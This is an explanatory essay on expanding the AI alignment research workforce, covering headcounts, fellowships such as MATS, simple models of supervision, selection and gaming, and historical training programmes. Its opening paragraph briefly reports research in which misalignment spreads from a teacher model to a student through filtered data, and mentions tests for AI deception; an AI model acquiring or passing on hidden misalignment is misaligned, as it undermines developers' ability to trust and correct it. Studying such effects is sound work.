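# Expanding the alignment research workforce quickly without lowering research quality

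## The alignment workforce and what "dilution" means

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Some look inside a model to work out how it arrives at an answer. Others write tests for deception, or look for ways to get useful work out of a model that nobody yet trusts. In one project, new research fellows at the AI company Anthropic studied a "teacher" model with a preference for owls. The teacher generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the preference too. Anthropic reports that misalignment can spread the same way, even when the training data is rigorously filtered, but only when both models share a base model.

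The field is small, and many of the people who fund and run it want it to grow quickly, mainly because time may be short. If very capable systems are a few years away, work that would take a small group two decades would arrive too late, so they want many people to work on different parts of the problem at once. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, noted that the leading AI companies had been growing two- to threefold a year, and wrote of enlarging the safety field ten- to a hundredfold in eight years. Ryan Kidd co-directs MATS, a fellowship that trains new researchers, so he has a stake in the answer. Tenfold growth over eight years requires about 33% a year, and a hundredfold requires about 78%. By Kidd's figures, the number of researchers was growing by 25% a year, which would multiply it by about six over the same period. Applications to MATS were rising by 80% a year, so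 plenty of people want to do the work. Kidd thinks the field lacks training programmes and founders, while employers complain of too few senior mentors.

The case for expanding quickly weakens if there is more time. In the discussion under Kidd's *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023), MATS replied that it had tried since 2022 to get as many people working in parallel as was prudent, but that slower, serial research would be wiser on longer timelines because rapid growth carries its own risks.

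### How many people do this work

The usual headcounts come from Stephen McAleese. For *Estimating the current and future number of AI safety researchers* (2022), he listed every organisation he could find and estimated the number of researchers at each from staff pages, questions to employees, published papers and posts, and LinkedIn. To include independent researchers and academics, he went through everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, in the previous six months. He estimated that there were about 300 technical researchers and 100 non-technical ones, the latter mostly in policy and governance. These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time people count as one, and "researcher" includes engineers and analysts. He defined "AI safety" as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. Most statistics use the label "AI safety", though others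 often apply it to work well outside alignment.

McAleese repeated the exercise in 2025 and counted about 1,100 staff, of whom 600 were technical and 500 non-technical. A doubling in three years is growth of about 26% a year, and the curve he fitted to the technical data gave 21%. Neither rate deserves much weight. The 2025 list included organisations that the earlier one had missed, which inflates the apparent growth. The fitted curve assumes that each organisation had its present staff from the year it was founded, so it tracks when organisations began. McAleese also used data that Kidd supplied, so Kidd's similar figure of 25% is not independent confirmation.

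The totals are also uncertain. A commenter who checked the non-technical list in 2022 counted about 55, compared with McAleese's 93 at the time, and McAleese removed several entries in response. The larger error is probably an undercount, since a list of safety organisations misses university researchers who do similar work under another name.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) reviews the hiring and training documents Żurek could find in late April and lists a reliable headcount among the things the field still lacks. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates from company staffing that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If the technical workforce kept growing at 21 to 26%, it would now be around 730 to 760 people.

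By contrast, Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. She gives no method for the figure and had been in the field for only four months, though people with longer experience commented on her draft. Even if she is right, the field would not necessarily quadruple, because a headcount covers people in continuing work, whereas a fellow may spend only a few months on a project. For example, 2,250 people working full-time for twelve weeks would supply about 520 person-years. Some fellows also appear more than once. Clay went through more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships by hand and found that over 10% of fellows went on to do another one.

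Still, the number of trainees is large compared with the number of jobs. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of safety vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. That is about 1,200 a year, including posts in management, operations and policy as well as research.

### Ways in

Many people start with a university reading group or an introductory course. BlueDot, the best-known course provider, teaches the main arguments and research areas to people with little background. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) asked 38 leaders of organisations how newcomers should build their skills, and BlueDot's courses topped the list. Almost half of the rejection letters collected for *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) also referred the applicant to BlueDot, which is little help to someone who has already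 taken its courses.

The next stage includes bootcamps such as ARENA, which trains participants in the machine-learning engineering that empirical safety research requires, and part-time projects such as those at SPAR, where people work remotely under a mentor alongside a job or degree. The readiness grid in *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts both one level below the most competitive fellowships. A rejected applicant drew up this informal grid with help from an AI model and called it "somewhat vibes based".

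The most selective route short of a job is the full-time mentored fellowship, in which a new researcher spends some months on a project under an experienced one. Żurek found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The main example of such a fellowship is MATS, which originally stood for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of MATS admissions, expands the name as Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. MATS's *Summer 2022* page gives 31 fellows and 7 mentors for the first full-scale cohort, and its *Summer 2026* page gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

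Fellows apply first to a broad track and then to "streams", each with its own research agenda and one or more mentors, much as they would apply to doctoral supervisors. The main phase takes ten to twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley, with a smaller group in London. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan and deal with obstacles. They submit a research plan midway through and present their results at the end. Those who do well can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and about 80% of recent applicants got one.

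The number of fellows per mentor has fallen from more than four in 2022 to almost one, but this ratio doesn't show how many hours of supervision each fellow gets. Several mentors may share a project, and some hold group meetings instead of individual ones. MATS has also grown by adding cohorts, and announced in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* that it was moving to three a year. At 120 fellows each, that would be 360 people a year in a single programme, more than all the technical researchers McAleese counted in 2022. Not all of them would be alignment researchers, as MATS now has tracks for policy, biosecurity, and founding organisations.

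AI companies now run fellowships too. Anthropic's fellowship produced the owl experiment, and OpenAI began a pilot in September 2026 that runs until February 2027. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, talent programmes had received at least $70 million before Kairos, which runs SPAR, raised another $50 million.

A doctorate takes longer but offers years of supervision instead of weeks. Some foundations fund students who work on safety questions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes annual budgets for computing and conferences, access to the foundation's researchers, and up to an extra $40,000 a year for the highest-ranked applicants. Some people skip this training. An experienced engineer or scientist can answer an advertisement on the 80,000 Hours job board and learn the field after being hired.

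### Quality, taste and dilution

Good alignment research is correct and helps other researchers make AI systems do what people intend. Its usefulness is hard to judge because much of it concerns systems more capable than those available for testing. When a reader asked in 2023 what counted as good alignment research, MATS answered that the question was "very complicated and merits a post of its own".

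People therefore judge research quality by proxies, usually expert ratings (such as a mentor's score for a fellow's work), publications, citations, and what the researcher does afterwards. MATS advertises more than 215 publications in four years, over 17,000 citations, and an h-index of 59 (59 publications with at least 59 citations each). It also states that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. The first three figures are cumulative totals, which are almost useless for detecting a fall in quality because more fellows write more papers, old papers keep collecting citations, and an h-index almost never goes down. The employment share can fall, but it depends on how many jobs there are as well as on how good the alumni are. A mentor's rating is the most direct measure of the work, but the mentor has usually helped shape the project, and two mentors may want quite different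 things from a fellow.

Research taste is the ability to choose promising questions, scope them well and know when to drop them, without constant guidance. A fellowship can produce good papers without showing much about whether its fellows have this ability, because someone else often makes the hardest choice, what to work on. In the largest group of streams at MATS, dozens of established researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. In a cybersecurity stream, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. This is a sensible way to get a beginner through a first project in three months, and MATS expects fellows to become more independent as they go. Whether they have research taste becomes clearer later, when they have to pick questions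 for themselves or supervise others.

"Dilution" is a fall in research quality caused by growth, and people use the word for three different things.

- The average piece of work gets worse. This can happen while the field as a whole gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers produce 20 important papers a year and 400 would produce 50. The yield per researcher drops from one in five to one in eight, and there are 30 more important papers to read. Kidd accepted this trade in 2025: even if average researcher quality fell, he expected more impact overall.
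- Good work becomes harder to find. Here the cost falls on readers, grantmakers and admissions staff, who have more to sift. Kidd's answer was to keep standards high for grants and advanced programmes, tighten moderation on the forums, and cut funding as a last resort. That works as long as the filters do, and a larger crowd of applicants has more reason to learn what the filters reward.
- Newcomers fail to absorb a shared understanding: which problems matter, which approaches people have already tried, why a neat result might not carry over to a more capable system. Selection does less against this one, because a technically excellent recruit can lack that understanding as easily as a weak one.

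People disagree about growth partly because they have different kinds of dilution in mind. According to Kidd, an influential 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the field. He wrote in 2025 that he did not really understand this concern. His replies address average quality well and filtering reasonably well, but they barely discuss lost understanding.

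### The complaints of 2023

Two years earlier, Kidd had taken critics of rapid growth more seriously. He listed three complaints about programmes like his own, called them "real and important", and described what MATS was doing about each.

One complaint was that programmes were producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs or further training places. Kidd replied that alumni create jobs. Three had already started teams or organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and he expected rising interest in AI to bring more employers and funders. He also counted alumni who went back to universities or industry as successes, provided they did more alignment-relevant work or gained skills for a later move. That is reasonable, but it makes the complaint harder to test, because someone who leaves because they can't find a job can still be counted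 as a success.

Another was that trainees would end up in capabilities work, meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful, and so speed up the progress the field worries about. Kidd thought most fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the median one was already a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. MATS also recruited mainly through safety networks and paid less than an industry internship. He estimated that one more typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten more typical capabilities researchers. If a cohort sent five people into capabilities work, which he considered very unlikely, the harm would cancel the good done by at most one safety researcher. This conclusion depends almost entirely on his estimate, which he supported with little more than the remark that most capabilities researchers do pointless work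 and that safety has more easy gains left.

The complaint closest to dilution was that growth weakens the field's collective thinking by bringing in people who are naive or defer too much to their seniors. One month into the in-person phase, MATS had fellows write a plan that named the danger they were addressing and explained how their project would help. It also invited speakers who disagreed with one another, let fellows change mentors, and told them to "download but don't defer" when a mentor explained a view of the problem. Kidd added that fellows spent far more time with their peers than with mentors, which he thought encouraged them to question assumptions. It may well do so, but newcomers who learn mostly from one another can avoid a mentor's mistakes and also miss the mentor's reasoning.

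## How fast growth could lower quality: simple models

Growth could lower the quality of alignment research in several ways. Senior researchers may run out of time to train people, programmes may have to admit weaker applicants, newcomers may outnumber the people who could teach them, and applicants may learn to imitate whatever selectors look for. Simple arithmetic shows how large each effect could be and under what conditions it would matter. Numbers below without a source are illustrative.

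### Supervision

Suppose each mentor trains *k* people at a time and the training takes *T* years, so that *k/T* people finish each year for every mentor. If a share *f* of them become mentors, and a share *d* of existing mentors leave each year, the pool of mentors grows at an annual rate of

*kf/T − d*

If each mentor has two trainees, training takes three years, a quarter of trainees become mentors and 5% of mentors leave each year, the number of mentors grows by about 12% a year. This is a slight overestimate, because the people finishing now started when there were fewer mentors. If everyone takes exactly three years, growth is nearer 10%. It is slower still if people need more years after training before they can mentor.

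Giving each mentor four trainees instead of two would raise the mentor pool's growth rate from 12% to 28% if nothing else changed. But *f* probably depends on *k*. If doubling the group halves each trainee's chance of becoming a mentor, growth stays at 12%, and the programme produces twice as many graduates but no more new mentors. If the chance falls by more than half, the field ends up with fewer mentors than it would have had with smaller groups.

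Kidd's targets look demanding on these assumptions. For the mentor pool to grow tenfold in eight years, 57% of trainees would have to become mentors. Hundredfold growth would require the pool to grow by 78% a year, but it would grow by only 62% even if every trainee became a mentor. The field would have to shorten the training, bring in experienced scientists from elsewhere, or let mentors become an ever smaller share of the workforce.

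Fellowships seem to escape this problem because their *T* is so short, but that *T* leaves out the supervision fellows still need before they can mentor. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported 63 fellows and 20 mentors at MATS in the winter of 2023–24. Two such cohorts a year would come to 6.3 fellows per mentor, and the pool would grow at 12% if only one fellow in 38 became a mentor. The calculation should also include the time of whoever supervises the fellow after the first ten or twelve weeks, through the extension, the doctorate or the first job.

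Some evidence suggests that *f* falls as *k* rises. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers. Organisations therefore prefer to hire people who need little supervision. This could prolong the shortage of senior researchers, because juniors who are not hired do not become seniors. But the interviews give no estimate of how quickly *f* falls, and the case for or against larger groups depends on that rate.

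*f* can also be low because there are few open posts, regardless of supervision. In *Too Many Ph.D. Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (2013), Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue borrowed the term "reproductive number" from epidemiology for the number of new PhDs that one professor trains in a career, and estimated it at 7.8 for engineering in the United States. Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021 and got an average of 8.1 over a 20-year career. If the number of posts stays constant, only one of those 8.1 can take over the professor's job, so *f* is about 12%. That figure depends on the assumption, since Roy and colleagues did not follow individual graduates.

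In the formula above, 8.1 PhDs over twenty years is about 0.4 a year, which at an *f* of 12% just replaces the professors who leave. If universities had posts for half of the graduates, the number of professors could grow by 15% a year. So American engineering has plenty of training capacity but too few jobs. Alignment may be short of training capacity or jobs, and a low *f* would not show which. To find out, someone would need to record which trainees later supervise others, and compare trainees from large and small groups who finished in the same year and so faced the same job market.

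### Selection

Now suppose a programme scores its applicants and admits from the top. Let the score have a correlation of 0.5 with later research performance, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one (how well real admission scores predict performance is a question for the programmes' records). If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the average performance of the people admitted is

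*r × φ(z)/p*

standard deviations above the average applicant. Here *r* is the correlation, *p* the share admitted, *z* the cutoff score, and *φ(z)* the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. Recruiters can look the result up in O'Reilly's *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score*.

Admitting the top 5% gives an average of 1.03, and admitting the top 10% gives 0.88. The people added by the expansion average 0.72. So the expansion lowers the standard, though less than one might fear. Because the score leaves so much unexplained, about 36% of the added people would do better than the average member of the original group.

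The loss is even smaller when the score is a poor predictor. With a correlation of 0.2, the top 5% average 0.41 and the top 10% average 0.35. Under this model, the closer fellowship admissions are to a lottery, the less larger cohorts lower the standard, though people sometimes complain about both.

All this assumes that the pool of applicants stays the same. If applications double along with places, the programme still admits 5%, and quality doesn't fall as long as the new applicants are as good as the old ones. They may be weaker, because people who have cared about a subject for years tend to apply as soon as a programme opens, and later pools contain fewer of them. A low admission rate is therefore weak evidence of a high standard. If the average applicant were 0.2 standard deviations weaker, the top 5% would average 0.83, which is worse than if the programme had doubled its intake from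 the original pool.

Comparing fellows' admission scores with the quality of their work is the natural way to check the model, but it badly understates how well the score predicts performance. This is because of range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when it is measured only among people who have already been selected. Fellows all have high scores, so their scores differ little, while everything else that affects performance varies almost as much as it does among all applicants. A correlation of 0.5 among all applicants shrinks to about 0.23 within the top 10% and 0.21 within the top 5%. With 60 fellows, chance alone could put the measured correlation anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.44, so a programme with a useful score could find no evidence that it is useful.

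The psychologist Cyril Burt called this mistake a "time-honoured fallacy" more than half a century before Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) quoted him in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*. The mistake also affects real programmes that are about as selective as assumed here. *How selective are psychology graduate programs?* found that 253 doctoral-level programmes admitted 11% of applicants on average, which lowered the correlations that earlier studies had reported between entrance-exam scores and later performance.

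A second distortion arises when a programme adds several scores together, as most do. Someone with a weak coding test gets in only if the rest of the application is strong, so among those admitted, strength on one measure goes with weakness on another. In a simulation by Zimmermann and colleagues, two scores were unrelated among 1,000 applicants but had a correlation of −0.71 among the 200 with the highest totals. The correlation between one of the scores and later success fell from 0.57 to 0.37.

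Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022), in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, use basketball to illustrate the problem. Height helps players score, yet among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season they found no significant correlation between height and points scored. The shorter players had reached the league by being exceptional in other ways. A lack of variation in height doesn't explain the result, since the players ranged from 5'9" to 7'3". Huber and colleagues also simulated an admissions system that gave weight to a worthless test. Among admitted students, test scores correlated negatively with performance, because those who got in on their scores were weak on everything that mattered, so in such a system a correlation of zero is evidence that the test works.

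Statisticians can partly correct this second distortion. Huber and colleagues knew of no way to do so, but Zimmermann and colleagues had tested three methods that recovered the true correlation quite well on average. Those methods also need the scores of rejected applicants, and they work only if the recorded scores account for the decisions. They can't correct for a mentor who picks a fellow because of a good conversation that was never scored. The estimates also get less precise as selection gets tighter. At a 10% admission rate, single estimates from the best method were typically off by about 0.09. A more direct test is to admit some people who would normally be rejected. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a study of learner drivers in which candidates who had failed the theory test took the practical one anyway. A fellowship could similarly reserve a few places for applicants drawn at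 random from below its cutoff.

### Newcomers and shared understanding

Even excellent recruits need time to learn what a field already knows. If a field grows by a fraction *g* each year and nobody leaves, then two years ago it was smaller by a factor of (1 + *g*)², and everyone beyond that number has arrived since. The share of people with less than two years in the field is therefore

*1 − 1/(1 + g)²*

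The share is higher when people also leave, because some arrivals replace those who left. The last column below assumes that 10% leave each year, regardless of experience.

| Annual growth | Newcomers if nobody leaves | Newcomers if 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (Kidd's estimate of recent growth) | 36% | 48% |
| 33% (tenfold in eight years) | 43% | 54% |
| 78% (a hundredfold in eight years) | 68% | 74% |
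| 100% | 75% | 80% |

Critics of fast growth often compare it to the "Eternal September" of Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. In the 1980s and early 1990s its users were mostly computer professionals and hobbyists. Each September new university students got access and annoyed existing users by ignoring the etiquette. Over the following weeks the students either learned it or left. From late 1993 commercial internet providers opened Usenet to the general public, and newcomers began arriving all year round. In January 1994 one user wrote that September 1993 would go down in history as the September that never ended. AOL gave its subscribers access that March.

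Usenet's old September influxes of new users were tolerable because the community had time to recover between them. Fellowships also admit people in batches, and a programme that goes from two cohorts a year to three has less time to recover between them, even if no cohort gets bigger. The comparison is otherwise unfair to fellowships, because anyone could post on Usenet, whereas fellows have passed a demanding selection and meet a mentor every week.

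The formula has a tipping point only if we assume a limit on how many newcomers an experienced person can train. If the limit is one at a time, the field has too few experienced people to train them once newcomers pass half of the total. That happens at 41% annual growth if nobody leaves and at 27% if a tenth leave each year. The second figure is close to recent growth, but both depend on a limit I made up for illustration and on an arbitrary two-year period. Newcomers also cluster, so a first-time fellow may spend most of the day among other newcomers even when the field is growing slowly.

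A survey of when people entered the field would establish what share are newcomers. McAleese's headcounts estimate how many people each organisation employs, but not how long they have been doing this work. It would be more interesting to test whether people who arrive in fast-growing years, or in fast-growing parts of the field, more often repeat approaches that others have tried and abandoned. If they do not, a high share of newcomers may be harmless. It could even help where the field's shared understanding is wrong, since people who never learned why an idea was considered hopeless sometimes try it.

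### Gaming

The selection model treated an applicant's score as fixed, but in practice applicants find out what a programme rewards and work on that. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In fellowship admissions, the measure might be a coding test, a first-author paper, or fluency in the vocabulary of a mentor's research agenda.

Preparation makes a score less informative when it varies between applicants and has nothing to do with how good they are at research. For example, some applicants know a former fellow who will explain what the reviewers like. If everyone gains the same amount from preparation, the ranking stays the same. If practising for a coding test makes someone a better programmer, the score still reflects a real skill.

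If a score is ability plus noise, a correlation of 0.5 between score and ability means that the noise has three times the variance of ability. If unequal coaching then doubles the noise variance, the correlation falls to 0.38, and the average ability of the top 5% falls from 1.03 to 0.78 standard deviations above the mean. Doubling the intake while keeping an uncorrupted score would lower the average by less.

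Growth makes gaming of the selection process more likely because a larger field offers more jobs, money and prestige, and because reviewers with thousands of applications rely on signals they can check quickly. Greater selectivity offers little protection, since applicants have more reason to prepare for the test as the admission rate falls. Better applicants and better coaching would both raise scores, so rising scores alone are not enough to tell whether applicants have improved.

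The same danger applies to one remedy that employers suggested to MATS Research, a standard evaluation of each fellow by their mentor. Employers wanted this because they find ordinary academic references useless: "every professor says their students are brilliant". A mentor's score would be more informative at first, but once jobs depend on it, mentors who like their fellows will feel the same pressure as professors to overpraise them.

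If gaming is a serious problem, an admission signal should predict later work less well as it becomes better known, and a new task that applicants have not seen should predict it better than an old one. Range restriction makes the decline very hard to detect within a programme. In the coaching example, the correlation among admitted fellows would fall only from 0.21 to 0.15, and distinguishing that fall from chance would take about 2,000 fellows before the change and another 2,000 after it. Comparing the old task with an unseen one is more practical, particularly if the programme sets the unseen task but ignores the result when deciding whom to admit.

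### The case for growth

So far, quality has meant average quality. The average matters less if research impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce most of the value. A field's success would then depend mainly on how many of those people it finds, and it could tolerate a lot of mediocre work.

In the selection model, admitting a larger share of applicants lowers the cohort's average quality but increases the number of exceptional researchers in it. Here, an applicant is exceptional if their research performance would be at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average applicant's, which is true of about one in 160. If selection scores and research performance have a correlation of 0.5, a programme that admits the top 5% of applicants admits about 40% of the exceptional ones, and a programme that admits the top 10% admits 56%. The share of exceptional people in the cohort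 falls from about one in 20 to one in 29, but their number rises by 41%.

Nobody has measured how heavy the tail is in alignment research. Statistics about science in general often measure something other than the importance of a researcher's work. For example, *Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients* cites a finding that only 1% of scientists publish continually, but this reflects staying power and the availability of jobs, and a person can publish every year without producing anything important. There may also be a negative tail of people who do unusually large harm. A persuasive founder who leads twenty good researchers into a mistaken agenda does more harm than twenty mediocre researchers working separately.

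The larger difficulty is that a field gains little from exceptional people if it has no time to develop them. In the example above, expansion finds 41% more of them, but this gain disappears if each one's chance of developing falls by 29%. A fall that large is quite possible, because doubling a cohort without adding mentors halves the supervision per fellow. Weak work also takes up senior researchers' time outside the programmes. If 3,000 newcomers each post one project and an expert spends twenty minutes on each, that takes 1,000 hours, or more than half a year of full-time work, before anyone has received useful feedback.

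Open-source software has recently run into this problem. According to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026), AI has made it easy to produce code and bug reports, but reviewing them takes as much work as before. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports after a surge of AI-generated ones that each took hours to check. This happened even though most contributors meant well. Some projects now accept contributions only from people who have been invited or vouched for by a trusted maintainer. GitHub acknowledges that these restrictions can most affect first-time contributors acting in good faith. A growing research field that protected its senior researchers in this way would lose some of the newcomers it expanded to find.

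The number of outstanding researchers should eventually show whether expansion is worthwhile. If the heavy-tail argument holds, that number should keep rising with the number of entrants, even while their average quality falls, but if senior attention is the real limit, it should level off. One cohort isn't enough to tell, because a group of 120 fellows drawn from the top 5% would contain about six exceptional people, and chance alone could easily make it four or eight.

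## Historical cases: fellowships and retraining courses

Enrolment at American PhD-granting graduate schools rose from a little over 400 in 1877 to 4,392 in 1897, or about 13% a year. In 1910 Henry Pritchett, president of the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, complained that this growth had done very little for research. *An Historical View*, the National Academies' history of postdoctoral training, quotes his claim that opening a graduate school had "practically put an end to research" in many institutions. He argued that professors who might have become investigators had to hold seminars and find thesis topics for ever more degree candidates. He was describing a shortage of supervision, and graduate enrolment was growing about half as fast as alignment research is now.

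Three later programmes have a much better reputation. The first, started in 1919, paid new PhDs to do research. The second, started in 1945, was a summer course that taught virus research to outsiders. The third, started in 1994, put physicists and mathematicians into neuroscience laboratories. All three resemble today's alignment fellowships and bootcamps closely enough to be worth studying, though they are remembered partly because they went well.

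### The National Research Council fellowships

The National Academy of Sciences created the National Research Council in 1916 to organise American science for the war. When the war ended, the physicist Robert Millikan, the Council's executive officer, discussed a new kind of fellowship with George Vincent, president of the Rockefeller Foundation. At the time, new PhDs who stayed in universities could expect heavy teaching loads and little time for research. In March 1919 the Foundation promised $500,000 over five years to support young researchers in physics and chemistry.

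The Foundation left the selection of fellows to the Council because its trustees felt that neither they nor their staff knew enough science to evaluate research proposals, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation Contributions to Physics Research*. The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Kohler on Research Board* named two local members of the board that oversaw the fellowships, the Harvard chemist Elmer Kohler and Arthur Noyes, who directed a research laboratory at MIT. The board wanted people who had already shown "a high order of ability in research", according to the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *National Research Fellowships in Physics and Chemistry* (1919). Six physicists and seven chemists received awards in the first year.

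Fellows needed the equivalent of a doctorate. Fellowships lasted one year, and the Council could renew them. During term, fellows could spend at most a fifth of their time on teaching or advanced courses. The Council required hosts to offer productive researchers to guide the fellow, assistants and mechanics, instruments, machine tools, and money for supplies. These requirements concentrated the fellows in a few places. Up to 1938, the fourteen most popular universities hosted 946 stays, and Harvard, Princeton, Chicago and Caltech accounted for 56% of them. Almost a quarter of fellows went abroad.

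The programme was also small. It soon expanded into medicine and biology and had supported 1,359 people by 1949, but only 196 of them were physicists, an average of six or seven a year. At its current size and schedule, MATS would admit almost twice 196 people in a year.

By 1950, 65 of the 1,359 fellows had been elected to the National Academy of Sciences and three had won Nobel prizes, with several more to follow. About 64% held teaching posts, including 53% of the physicists, so many were in a position to train others. In a survey of 500 scientists whom their peers had recently picked out as leaders, more than half had held postdoctoral positions, mostly these fellowships. Of those, 85% thought the experience had contributed much to their later achievements, and the other 15% thought moderately. Millikan called the fellowships the "most effective agency" in the scientific development of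 American life in his lifetime. The Rockefeller Foundation had spent about $5 million on them, or roughly $3,700 per fellow.

None of this shows how much the fellowships contributed. The board set out to find the best young scientists in the country, and many of them would have had distinguished careers anyway. The survey asked people who had succeeded, and such people tend to speak kindly of their training. Millikan had helped to design the programme and then ran Caltech, which hosted 93 of the fellows. To estimate the effect, a historian would need to trace the applicants whom the board narrowly rejected. Economists have done something similar for the NIH Associate Training Program, which trained young physicians in research.

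Physics also received a lot of other money. Another Rockefeller board gave $2.5 million to Caltech, $2.5 million to Chicago and $2 million to Princeton to build up their physics, which together exceeded what the fellowships cost in thirty years. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes how Caltech turned from a small engineering school into a world-renowned centre of quantum physics during the 1920s, as young researchers including Robert Oppenheimer and Linus Pauling gathered around Millikan's faculty. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the fellowships, the new laboratories, the faculty, or the luck of having quantum mechanics to work on. They probably reinforced one another, since a fellowship is more useful in a good laboratory.

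Still, the programme avoided the problem that Pritchett had described. It added researchers only where someone had the time and equipment to train them, and it freed them from the teaching that was taking up everyone else's time. Wickliffe Rose, who ran a sister programme for foreign scientists, planned to find the "inspiring productive men" in physics, chemistry and biology, ask each whether he was willing to train students from other countries and how many he could take at one time, and only then send the students. A programme that works in this order can't outgrow its supervision capacity by much unless the mentors overestimate how many students they can train.

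### The phage course

Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist, was one of the scientists who came to America on Rockefeller money. He had turned to biology after hearing the physicist Niels Bohr lecture on light and life in 1932, and he arrived at Caltech in 1937 intending to study fruit fly genetics. He told the Caltech Archives in an interview that he found the papers in the field forbidding and made little progress. Then he met Emory Ellis, a physical chemist who was studying bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria.

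Ellis had taught himself the field with some petri dishes, a steriliser and a litre of Los Angeles sewage. He spread a mixture of phage and bacteria on a dish and left it overnight. The bacteria grew into a cloudy layer, except where a virus particle had landed and its descendants had killed the bacteria around them, leaving a clear hole about a millimetre wide, called a plaque. Anyone could count the plaques the next morning and so count the viruses. Delbrück said this was beyond his wildest dreams of doing simple experiments "on something like atoms in biology". A physicist with no training in biology could learn the method quickly and might find out within a day that an idea was wrong.

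During the 1940s Delbrück worked with Salvador Luria, who had trained in medicine, Alfred Hershey and a few others. They hoped to understand the gene by learning how one virus particle could enter a bacterium and produce some 200 copies in half an hour. At first researchers in the wider field could hardly build on one another's results, because most used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what colleagues called the "phage treaty", in which the participants agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993) presents this as the technical decision that made results from different laboratories comparable.

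Luria thought the work would never become important unless more people joined, and he was probably the one who pressed for a course. Delbrück had already tried to teach one to undergraduates at Vanderbilt University, but it had been hopeless because the students could not divide 5 × 10⁷ by 3 × 10⁴. He reckoned that teaching them would have taken another three weeks. So when Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945) advertised the new course, it announced an admission test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions, and did not ask for any biology.

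Delbrück taught the three-week course, from 23 July to 11 August 1945, with two assistants. Four of the six students already had doctorates, including a professor of bacteriology, and the others were a graduate student in chemistry and an Icelander on a Rockefeller fellowship. They spent half of every Monday, Wednesday and Friday in the laboratory and half of each day in between analysing and discussing their own results. The laboratory warned them not to plan any other work.

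In the first session the students prepared a stock of phage, counted it by plaques, picked out bacteria that had become resistant, and isolated a new phage from faeces. By the fifth session they were doing the group's basic measurement, the one-step growth experiment. The student infects bacteria, then dilutes the culture so much that newly released phages rarely find another bacterium to infect. The plaque count stays level while the phages multiply inside the cells, then jumps as the cells burst. The level period shows how long a phage takes to multiply, and the size of the jump shows how many copies each cell releases. Two sessions later the students repeated the experiment more precisely. In the last session they infected bacteria with two kinds of phage at once and saw one exclude the other.

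Several stayed on to do small projects. The graduate student, Phyllis Margaretten, tried to study a new virus that the class had isolated. It often failed to form plaques unless the dish contained twice the usual amount of broth, and she could not get it to multiply well in liquid. She suggested in her report that the standard laboratory viruses might be easy to handle because researchers throw out the difficult ones early. She had found out something about the limits of the treaty within weeks of learning the technique.

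### What the course achieved

Cold Spring Harbor gave the course every summer for 26 years, to well over 400 students. Delbrück was the principal instructor only for the first three, so the format did not depend on his presence. The students ranged from recent PhDs to the physicist Leo Szilard, who took the course in 1947. Of the about 130 students who attended the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. Delbrück described this as "only a few", but pointed out that the course also produced quite a number of people who could read the phage literature with understanding. Such people are useful to a young field, which needs reviewers, collaborators and critics as well as full-time recruits.

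Here too, the figures do not show what would have happened without the course. The National Academy of Sciences memoir says cautiously that the 30 must at least have had their initial interest confirmed. Rollin Hotchkiss, from the first class, later did much of the work that persuaded sceptics that genes are made of DNA. But he already worked at the Rockefeller Institute, where Oswald Avery's group had made the discovery, so it is hard to credit his later work to three weeks at Cold Spring Harbor.

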